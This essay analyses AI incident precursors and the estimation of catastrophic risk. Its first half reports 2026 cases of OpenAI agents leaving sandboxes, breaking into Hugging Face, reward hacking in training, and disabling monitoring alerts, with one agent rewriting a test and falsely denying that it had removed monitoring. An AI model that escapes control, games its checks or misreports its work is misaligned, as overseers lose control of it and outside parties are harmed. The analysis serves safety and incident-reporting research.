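| An agent leaves its sandbox during training | September 20 | Within minutes, according to California | Late September |
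| Coding agents disable parts of a monitoring system | October 3 and 6 | The same days | October 20 |

Other developers had similar delays. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into outside organizations during tests dating back to April, and in September Google confirmed a case from May. Meta also said in the weeks after the July attack that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

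OpenAI and California disagree about the order of events in July. OpenAI writes that an internal alert on July 19 led its staff to the connection with Hugging Face a day later, and that they then informed Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against the company on November 16, alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. Either way, Hugging Face had published news of a break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

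The more recent cases were discovered much faster. OpenAI took about two months to learn of the Medicare access and only hours to notice the October incidents. This probably reflects better monitoring, but any such table also omits recent incidents that take longer to discover. An October incident that takes two months to discover would not appear until December.

### Which events could have served as warnings

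OpenAI could not have learned from the Medicare access before July, because it didn't know the access had happened. The Anthropic and Google cases could have helped only if those companies already knew of them and told OpenAI privately. This resembles the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, whose lessons never reached Three Mile Island, except that several AI companies had related accidents within a few months.

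OpenAI had its own warnings. An earlier model had posted to GitHub, a public website where programmers share code. This was much milder than a break-in, but it also involved a model acting outside its developer's systems. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and some agents accessing the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board but advised that the test didn't need to stop.

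The clearest warning came on July 5. The agents' heavy use had crashed the shared software service, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, closed the weaknesses they had found and told its developer about the flaw. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day by another route.

The June alert may have been less telling than it looks in hindsight, since security staff deal with many alerts that lead nowhere. That excuse is weaker for July 5, when the responders already knew that the breach was serious. They acted quickly, but they treated the breach as a software fault and repaired it, which left the agents' tendency to look for such faults in place. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet realize that the message board existed or that the communication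 between agents mattered. Other staff, however, had seen the board in May and again in June.

OpenAI calls the July attack the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. California calls it "entirely foreseeable". None of the three conditions was rare in this test. The test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved, OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. The conditions also reinforced each other, because a persistent agent with an impossible task is more likely to search until it finds a message board. Multiplying their separate probabilities would therefore make the combination look less likely than it was. An attack on Hugging Face in particular would have been hard to predict, but by July 5 it was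 reasonable to expect another escape from the sandbox.

### Precursors that make the next one more likely

One failure during AI training can make similar failures more likely, whereas a valve that sticks open doesn't make other valves stick. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning, in which software scores the result of each attempt and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more common. If an agent gets a high score by breaking a rule and nobody notices, training makes rule-breaking more likely.

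OpenAI found examples when it reviewed the training of the model behind the attack. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied it and received full credit. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but its tools didn't allow this. It gave itself extra privileges on the machine, changed the time and also scored well.

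The review also measured how such behavior changed during training. In one of the training runs behind the model, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment. The overall rate of unauthorized messages between agents stayed about the same, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply. Anyone monitoring only the overall rate would have missed this increase. The count of nuclear precursors can mislead in the same way.

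So an unnoticed precursor in training is a missed warning, and it can also raise the probability of the accident. This makes early detection more valuable than it is for ordinary machinery. Closing the loophole an agent used may also not be enough, because the model that learned to look for loopholes is still running. The agents that built the July message board came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use.

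### Acting before anyone has confirmed harm

On June 27, the staff on call had to decide whether to stop a test because of suspicious activity that had not yet hurt anyone. A policy of waiting until harm is confirmed would lose the main benefit of stopping.

A simple comparison shows when stopping is worthwhile. If pausing costs $C$, a break-in would cost $L$, and pausing would prevent it, then staff should pause when the probability $p$ of a break-in satisfies

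$$pL > C \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose a pause costs \$50,000 in lost time and a break-in costs \$10 million. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 1 in 200. Someone who waits for confirmation is in effect using a threshold close to 100%. If the possible loss were \$10 billion, the threshold would fall to 1 in 200,000.

By the same arithmetic, companies can't justify pausing for every alert. If only 1 alert in 500 came before a \$10 million break-in, pausing for every alert would cost \$25 million for each break-in prevented. Staff also learn to ignore alerts when pauses are frequent, which is why the Department of Veterans Affairs sent out so few. When the possible loss is very large, the formula justifies pausing for almost any alert, so it is useful only if someone can tell a probability of 1 in 1,000 from one in a million, which nobody can yet do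 reliably for AI agents.

After the attack, OpenAI adopted a rule that partly avoids the need for a number. An AI monitor reads the agents' reasoning and actions, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June staff needed a reason to stop the test.

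OpenAI says that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the monitor already knowing about the attack. Judging the monitor also requires knowing how often it pages staff about harmless activity and how well it detects incidents that its designers haven't seen.

According to California's complaint, as IBTimes UK describes it, an agent left its sandbox during a training run on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours before people intervened. If this is accurate, OpenAI's detection had improved much more than its response.

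### When agents switch off the alarm

AI agents can also cause the systems that monitor them to fail. *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026), a Japanese report from Mynavi News, describes two cases from October in which coding agents inside OpenAI weakened the system meant to detect their misbehavior.

On October 3, a researcher asked an agent to turn employee feedback from a chat service into test tasks. To prevent leaks, the researcher told it not to send messages. When a fault in the monitoring system interrupted the work, the agent passed the job to a subagent, a second agent working under it. The subagent at first planned to keep the monitor's required alerts. The main agent decided that the ban on messages also covered these alerts and had them turned off. The monitor went on recording problems but no longer alerted the researcher.

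On October 6, another agent was moving a function into new code. A different agent had warned it not to disable monitoring, even temporarily, but its subagent removed the monitoring and rewrote a test that checked for the monitoring to check that it was absent. When someone asked whether the monitoring was still in place, the main agent said it had not removed any active monitor. OpenAI considers that statement false.

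OpenAI has not concluded that the agents were deliberately avoiding oversight. The agents may have put the assigned task first without accounting for the monitoring's purpose. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) quotes the company as saying it doesn't "yet have a satisfying explanation".

Neither case reached OpenAI's highest severity level, so neither led to an automatic stop. Nuclear regulators would probably treat a comparable fault differently, since a broken backup generator can count as a precursor even if the plant never needs it. By the same reasoning, a disabled monitor deserves a high rating even if the agent does nothing else wrong. Most safety calculations also assume that an alarm and the thing it watches fail independently, and an agent that disables its monitor undermines that assumption. OpenAI has since strengthened an automatic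 reviewer so that it can detect and stop attempts to disable monitoring.

### Where reports could go

In 2026, most of what outsiders learned about these incidents came from the companies involved. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database could not have provided the information in time, because they depend largely on news coverage and OpenAI didn't disclose the events of May and June until August. Such databases would be more useful for studying warnings if each entry recorded when an event happened, when the developer discovered it and when it became public. Sorting entries only by publication date would put the Medicare access after the attack on Hugging Face, although the access happened more than three weeks earlier.

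*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* sets out seven choices that anyone creating a better system has to make.

| Design dimension | Question for an AI reporting system |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Is it for learning, for holding companies responsible, or both? |
| Actors | Who sends reports, and who receives them? |
| Type of incident | Which kinds of event belong in the system? |
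| Level of risk materialization | Must harm have happened, or do near misses and hazards count? |
| Enforcement | Do companies have to report, or may they choose? |
| Anonymity | Does the system protect the identity of people who report? |
| Action after a report | Who investigates, and who hears about the result? |

For early warning, the most important part of a reporting rule is how far a risk must materialize before companies have to report it. If they had to report only confirmed harm to outsiders, OpenAI would not have had to report the message board of May or the internal breach of June, even though these were its best warnings. Requiring companies to report such events would produce many more reports, most of them about events that never lead to harm. The agency receiving the reports would need enough staff to read them, which the aviation reporting system didn't always have.

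The choice of goal creates a harder conflict because AI companies have nothing like the protection that aviation gives pilots who report their own mistakes. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, is voluntary and began with six reports on model behavior from the previous six months. Two months later, California cited the company's own disclosures in its lawsuit, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Companies that see this may disclose less. But the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of other incidents and discouraging employees from raising safety concerns, and a purely voluntary system would not solve either problem. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state and that every major AI developer faces the same problem. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

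Aviation offers a model for separating the two goals. A regulator could require reports of serious events, while a separate body with no power to punish collected reports of near misses in confidence. But confidentiality would be harder to maintain than in aviation because only a few companies train the most capable models, so removing a company's name from a report may not hide which one it was.

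METR wants outsiders to investigate as well. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal for investigators to establish what happened, whether particular training runs caused it and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, but investigators could publish the basic facts sooner if they ran a narrower one. METR's July inquiry was narrower and depended on OpenAI's cooperation. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that, while drafting, it considered how to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. Investigators with a legal right of access would not have to consider this, because they would not need an invitation.

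### Counts without exposure

The largest published count comes from the California Attorney General, who alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK, the company had made 27 such incidents public by the time of the lawsuit, and the larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks.

Neither number gives a rate. Eighty losses of control in a hundred thousand test runs would be one in 1,250, while eighty in a hundred million would be one in 1.25 million. The count also depends on what "loss of control" means, which could be anything from a single unauthorized web request to the attack on Hugging Face. That attack might count as one event, or as 700 if each agent is counted separately.

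At most about a third of the incidents were public, and they may not be typical of the rest. OpenAI might disclose the most serious cases because outsiders would discover them anyway, or it might prefer to disclose cases it has already fixed. The number of known incidents also rose partly because, after July, OpenAI reviewed millions of past training and test runs with better methods for finding this kind of behavior. An analyst who counted incidents by disclosure date would see a surge from August onward, even if agents had behaved the same way all year.

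OpenAI is in a much better position than outsiders to calculate a rate, because it knows how many runs it reviewed. It has already published some useful comparisons. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22 percent of the test, but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The relative rate of discussion is therefore

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. This is a practical warning sign because, before running a test, developers can look for tasks that no model ever solves. This check would not have removed the danger completely, since some unsolved tasks may just be very hard and OpenAI says it can't guarantee that every training task is solvable.

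Developers can also recreate an incident as a test. OpenAI built one that measures how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that accompany the company's commercial products could reduce the rate of these attempts more than a hundredfold. The July agents ran without those protections, so their behavior is a poor guide to how often the products would make such attempts. But a hundredfold reduction can still leave many failures if a product has far more than a hundred times as many users as the test had agents. The test also measures only a known danger, and after the repairs of early July the agents succeeded by finding a different route.

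### Calculating catastrophe risk from AI precursors

Adding up the precursors as nuclear analysts do requires giving each event a conditional probability of leading to a catastrophe, and the total depends almost entirely on the probability assumed. With California's figure of 80 and the same probability $p$ for every event, the expected number of catastrophes over the period that the events cover is $80p$. That is 0.00008 if $p$ is one in a million and 0.8 if $p$ is one in 100. The incident data don't show which value is closer to the truth.

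Nuclear analysts can do better because they have mapped the remaining safeguards, but nobody has done this for an AI agent that has broken into another company's servers. The complaint mentions attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks as possible consequences, but many steps separate the July attack from a long blackout, and nobody has measured their probabilities. For example, an agent would have to reach the grid's control systems and cause lasting damage before operators could intervene. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and it is unclear how often that aim would lead an agent to a power grid.

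The number of agents involved also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 700 attackers shared a message board and most ran on the same model, so their decisions were not independent. The July attack is closer to one trial than to 700 for estimating how often a group of agents attacks an outside company. METR's figure of over 90 percent for agents already on the board describes that group on that occasion, and a group with different leaders might have behaved differently.

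Analysts can make a more modest calculation, because break-ins by AI agents have now happened at several companies. They can study what comes before a break-in and check their conclusions against real cases. They could record how often unauthorized messages, network scanning or disabled monitors appear in test runs, and how often each leads to an escape. With exposure data from several developers, they could estimate a useful rate for escapes, but they would still have no cases from which to estimate how often an escape leads to a catastrophe.

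### How much a warning shot should change anyone's mind

People have drawn different conclusions from the July attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called it a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, the company attacked, said in November that the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI was close to zero. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that his figure is a personal judgment, and that measuring failures like those in July doesn't produce a rate for future catastrophes.

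Bayes' rule shows what they would need to know to settle the disagreement. Let $W$ be a warning such as the July attack and $C$ a catastrophe in the following years. Then

$$\frac{\Pr(C \mid W)}{\Pr(\text{no } C \mid W)} = \frac{\Pr(W \mid C)}{\Pr(W \mid \text{no } C)} \times \frac{\Pr(C)}{\Pr(\text{no } C)}$$

Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 1 percent and thinks such an attack would precede a catastrophe 90 percent of the time. If attacks like this would also happen in 60 percent of futures without a catastrophe, seeing one raises the probability only to about 1.5 percent. If they would happen in just 3 percent of those futures, seeing one raises it to about 23 percent.

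Nobody has measured either of the conditional probabilities. No AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no cases to check for earlier warning signals. More years of incidents without a catastrophe would help show how common such attacks are when nothing worse follows. They would not show how often a catastrophe is preceded by such an attack, or whether the first one would give any recognizable warning.

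## Expert forecasts and structured risk models

When analysts can't measure a probability, they can ask experts to estimate it. An expert may know how a system works, what went wrong with similar technology and which safeguards exist, and can combine this knowledge into one number even if the event has never happened. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risk assessment in public life, gives the example of the engineers who warned NASA against launching the space shuttle Challenger. The engineers had no large statistical trials, but NASA still had to choose between its options, which included doing nothing.

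Expert forecasts of rare AI catastrophes are hard to check. A weather forecaster who often gives a 30 percent chance of rain soon learns whether it rains on about 30 percent of those days. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are a poor fit for threats to humanity's survival, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find short-term questions that can stand in for the long-term ones.

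### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to adapt the tournament format in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. About half were experts in relevant fields. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about political and economic events no more than two years away.

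Over four stages, participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and revised both after discussion in teams. The institute offered prizes for good written reasons. For questions about the years after 2030, it also asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say and scored them on how close they came, a method called reciprocal scoring. This gives people an incentive to think carefully about a question that nobody can settle for decades. But someone who makes the same mistake as most other participants will still score well.

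Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction caused by AI. In these forecasts, "catastrophe" means that AI kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
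| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was almost six times as high as the superforecasters', and their estimate for 2030 was 35 times as high. Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions.

Participants with low forecasts argued that killing almost everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions of people live in remote places and humans would defend themselves. Those with high forecasts replied that AI could use many methods, including engineered pathogens and attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. Some teams thought the danger of letting AI run critical systems would be obvious enough to stop people from doing it, while others thought the gain in efficiency would be too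 tempting.

The two groups seem to have disagreed mostly about what would happen after powerful AI arrived, rather than when it would arrive. A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labor cheaply would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' median was still about six times as high, compared with nine times before. The comparison is rough, because only about 20 experts answered and the later question didn't specify that AI had to be the cause.

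### Why discussion changed so little

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when they can't be proven wrong for decades. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This group also overestimated how worried the others were.

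Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* offered more ordinary reasons for the persistent disagreement. They debated in written comment threads, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another reader noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Persistent disagreement can also be rational, because two people who start with very different priors need strong evidence to bring them together, and here the evidence was weak.

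The groups were not random samples of informed opinion. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a prominent concern, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The superforecasters were better at reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' forecasts, and people with high scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members had often discussed forecasts, so it is weak evidence that their low estimates were right.

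### How accurate the forecasts have been

The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3 percent and experts 8.6 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent.

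The experts did worse than the superforecasters on some questions about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity, for example, cost \$7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been \$4.50 and the experts' \$3.50. The experts had expected faster change in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

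Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a rule that assumes no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who always predicts that nothing will happen can look very accurate until a disaster occurs. The institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so the scores don't show whose estimate of catastrophe is better.

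Waiting until 2030 will hardly help with that question. If no AI catastrophe has happened by then, the result will favor the superforecasters' median over the experts' by

$$\frac{1-0.0001}{1-0.0035} \approx 1.003$$

Someone who began by thinking the two forecasts equally credible would move from 50 percent to about 50.1 percent in favor of the superforecasters.

### What experts forecast in 2026

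The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026. Participants estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, in two possible futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

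| Median expert forecast of a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert also gave a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was about 30 percent.

Forecasts for smaller disasters were much higher. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or \$100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Superforecasters are therefore not less worried than experts about AI in general. Some participants expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one could kill a tenth of humanity, which would help explain why someone might consider a smaller disaster likely but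 one of that size unlikely.

A median also conceals how much people disagree. A median of 5 percent could come from a panel in which everyone says 5 percent, or from one in which answers range from 0.01 to 60 percent. Statisticians can divide the total variation into two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within each forecast} + \text{variance between forecasters}$$

Experts' answers vary because each expert is uncertain (the within-forecast part) and because experts disagree with one another. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that each source accounted for roughly half of the variation across all the panel's questions. Surveying more experts would give a more precise estimate of the median, but it wouldn't make the typical expert less uncertain or reduce disagreement among experts.

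The 2026 survey closed on June 10, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so its forecasts don't reflect that incident. Comparing them with the next round's forecasts won't isolate the incident's effect, because much else happened in the same months.

### Finding events that would change a forecast

Experts who disagree about the chance of a catastrophe may still agree on what would change their minds. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to name nearer-term events that would help predict whether AI will cause human extinction. A conditional tree links such events to the final outcome and records how likely that outcome would be if each event did or did not happen.

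A good warning sign has to change the forecast a lot and also has to have a reasonable chance of happening. As an invented example, an expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 2 percent. There is a 10 percent chance that AI agents cause a national blackout by 2030. The expert's forecast would then rise to 11 percent, and otherwise it would fall to 1 percent. These numbers are consistent, because they average to the original forecast:

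$$0.1 \times 0.11 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.02$$

One measure of the event's value is the average squared change in the forecast:

$$0.1 \times (0.11-0.02)^2 + 0.9 \times (0.01-0.02)^2 = 0.0009$$

If the expert's probabilities are right, knowing the answer would also lower the expected Brier score by this amount, from 0.0196 to 0.0187, or about 5 percent. The Brier score is the measure of error that researchers used for the weather ensembles.

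Suppose a more dramatic event would raise the forecast to 50 percent but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Its value is about 0.00023, a quarter of the blackout's, because the expert will almost certainly learn nothing from watching for it. Events that everyone expects, or that would leave the forecast unchanged, are also poor choices.

The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters, according to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), which invited the public to forecast the most informative questions. Mantic, another site that carried them, lists these indicators:

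- AI causes "administrative disempowerment" before 2030.
- Revenue from deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030.
- Someone shuts down an AI system before 2050 because it showed power-seeking behavior.
- An AI catastrophe happens before 2050 and the response is insufficient.

These indicators differ a great deal as warnings. Revenue is easy to measure, but it is a better measure of how quickly AI is spreading than of whether it is dangerous. A shutdown could be good or bad news, since it would mean that a system had sought power but that people could still stop it. The last indicator would come very late. In Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), 23 forecasters gave a 75 percent chance that the response to such a disaster would be insufficient.

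The values also depend on people's guesses about how they would react. No one has observed how often catastrophes follow any of these events, so a conditional tree can't supply the probabilities needed to judge how much the July attack should change anyone's mind. But it does make people state their estimates before the event, when hindsight can't influence them. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* also describes putting your own probabilities into another person's tree to see where your conclusions differ.

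### Diagrams of how an accident could happen

Engineers often find it easier to estimate the probabilities of the individual failures in an accident than the probability of the whole accident. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards through its possible causes. If a power failure requires both the main supply and the generator to fail, the tree joins those causes with "and", and their probabilities multiply if they are independent. If either of two faults could stop the generator, the tree joins them with "or", and their probabilities roughly add when they are small. An event tree starts with an initial failure and branches forwards according to whether each safeguard works.

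Probabilistic risk assessment combines the two. The event tree sets out the possible sequences, and fault trees supply the chance that each safeguard fails. Nuclear analysts use models of this kind to calculate how close a precursor came to a meltdown. A basic version for AI agents might use these invented numbers. An agent tries to break into an outside company in 1 of every 1,000 test runs, and the sandbox, the monitor and the company's own defenses each fail once in 100 attempts, independently. Then

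$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

of runs end in a break-in. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from the records of similar pumps. The equivalent figure for a sandbox is less stable, because a persistent agent searches for the one weakness that gets it out.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but does not include fault and event trees among its recommended techniques. Koessler and Schuett think these trees may be too simple on their own, because an AI catastrophe could also involve interacting economic, political and social causes. They suggest several alternatives that give more attention to such interactions or to safeguards.

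A bow-tie diagram puts the dangerous event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. If the event is an AI agent breaking into a power company, the causes might include an impossible task and a criminal's instructions. Preventive controls, such as a sandbox, go on the lines between the causes and the event. Reactive controls, such as switching the grid to manual operation, go on the lines between the event and its consequences. The diagram makes it easy to spot a cause with no control, but it can hide how causes affect each other.

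System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from an outcome that people want to avoid and works back to how each control could fail to have its intended effect. This can reveal accidents in which no part is broken. For example, one of OpenAI's coding agents followed an instruction not to send messages, which it interpreted as including its monitor's alerts. An analyst using STPA would consider what could prevent an alert from reaching the researcher, including a conflicting instruction. But STPA can take a lot of work in a complex system, and it produces a list of dangerous situations without probabilities.

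Other techniques combine the judgments of several experts. In the Delphi technique, experts typically give estimates anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. In cross-impact analysis, experts also estimate how one event would change the probability of another, which helps when events are likely to happen together.

### Multiplying the steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used a chain of steps to estimate the risk from AI systems that seek power their developers didn't intend them to have. Hadshar reports Carlsmith's probabilities for the period up to 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

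| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People become able to build sufficiently capable AI systems at a reasonable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause great harm, such as over \$1 trillion in damage | 65% |

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \approx 0.14$$

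The chain helps people locate a disagreement. Two analysts with very different totals might find that they disagree only about the third step. But small differences across the steps also compound. The total is 25 percent if the estimate for every step is raised by ten percentage points, and 6 percent if every estimate is lowered by ten.

Analysts can also go wrong by estimating each step separately when the steps share a cause. Suppose someone accepts the first two probabilities but thinks there is an equal chance that controlling AI is hard or easy. If it is hard, each of the last two steps has a 90 percent chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10 percent chance. Each step therefore has an average probability of 50 percent. Multiplying those averages gives a total of 13 percent, but the steps tend to happen together, and the correct total is

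$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times \frac{0.9^2 + 0.1^2}{2} \approx 0.21$$

A chain can also leave out other routes to the same harm. Carlsmith's chain doesn't include criminals who deliberately use AI to cause damage on that scale. If such misuse had an independent 10 percent chance of happening, the total risk would rise from 14 to 22 percent.

Omissions matter far more when the original estimate is tiny. Suppose the engineers left out of the event tree for test runs a network connection that lets an agent bypass all three safeguards, and an agent uses it in one run in a million. The true rate of break-ins is then about a thousand times the calculated rate. Even perfect measurements of the three safeguards wouldn't reveal the error.

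### When the reasoning is less reliable than the estimate

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, develop this problem into a general argument. When a safety report calculates the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if the reasoning in the report is sound. Let $s$ be the chance that the argument is sound, $p$ the chance of disaster if it is, and $q$ the chance of disaster if it isn't. Then

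$$\Pr(\text{disaster}) = s\,p + (1-s)\,q$$

The report provides only $p$. Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the disaster would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it were:

$$\Pr(\text{disaster}) \approx 10^{-9} + 10^{-3}\times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

The result is about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the result.

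A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the theory, the model and the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because his theory of heat didn't include warming from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics, but they predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons instead of the actual 15 because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

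The main example in "Probing the Improbable" is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Physicists put the risk of one such disaster at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times that limit.

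Ord and colleagues report that the argument had a flaw, which nobody corrected until the collider had run for five years. The physicists had treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, without correcting for an anthropic shadow. If Thomas is right that no such correction is needed, the correction may be the mistake, but in either case capable researchers published an error in a safety argument about a risk to the whole Earth.

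According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who had worked on the safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ that it would destroy the Earth. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that figure as an overall probability. The collider has since run for years without destroying the Earth, but that would be the expected result whether the risk was $10^{-40}$ or one in a million.

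Independent arguments can reduce the chance that a safety conclusion is wrong. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. The safety analysis for the Geneva collider used three lines of argument: microscopic black holes should decay, they probably couldn't be both stable and electrically neutral, and if they were, they would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. But arguments that share an assumption can all fail together. If that assumption has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, adding more arguments that depend on it can't reduce the chance of a joint failure below that.

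### How far the argument goes

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that an act such as dropping a pencil won't end the world. They see no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers a similar objection, that anyone could block an activity by claiming it has a tiny chance of causing an enormous disaster, by arguing that the probabilities people give for AI are far from tiny. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent for extinction by 2100 is about 1 in 260.

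Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

The weakest part of the calculation is $q$, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. A flawed safety argument doesn't make an activity dangerous, so $q$ should be close to the risk a reasonable person would have estimated without the argument. If that is also one in a billion, the overall estimate doesn't change. For AI, experts and superforecasters disagree about what that prior estimate should be. The formula shows that a tiny estimate needs more support than one calculation, but it can't be used to determine how large the risk is.

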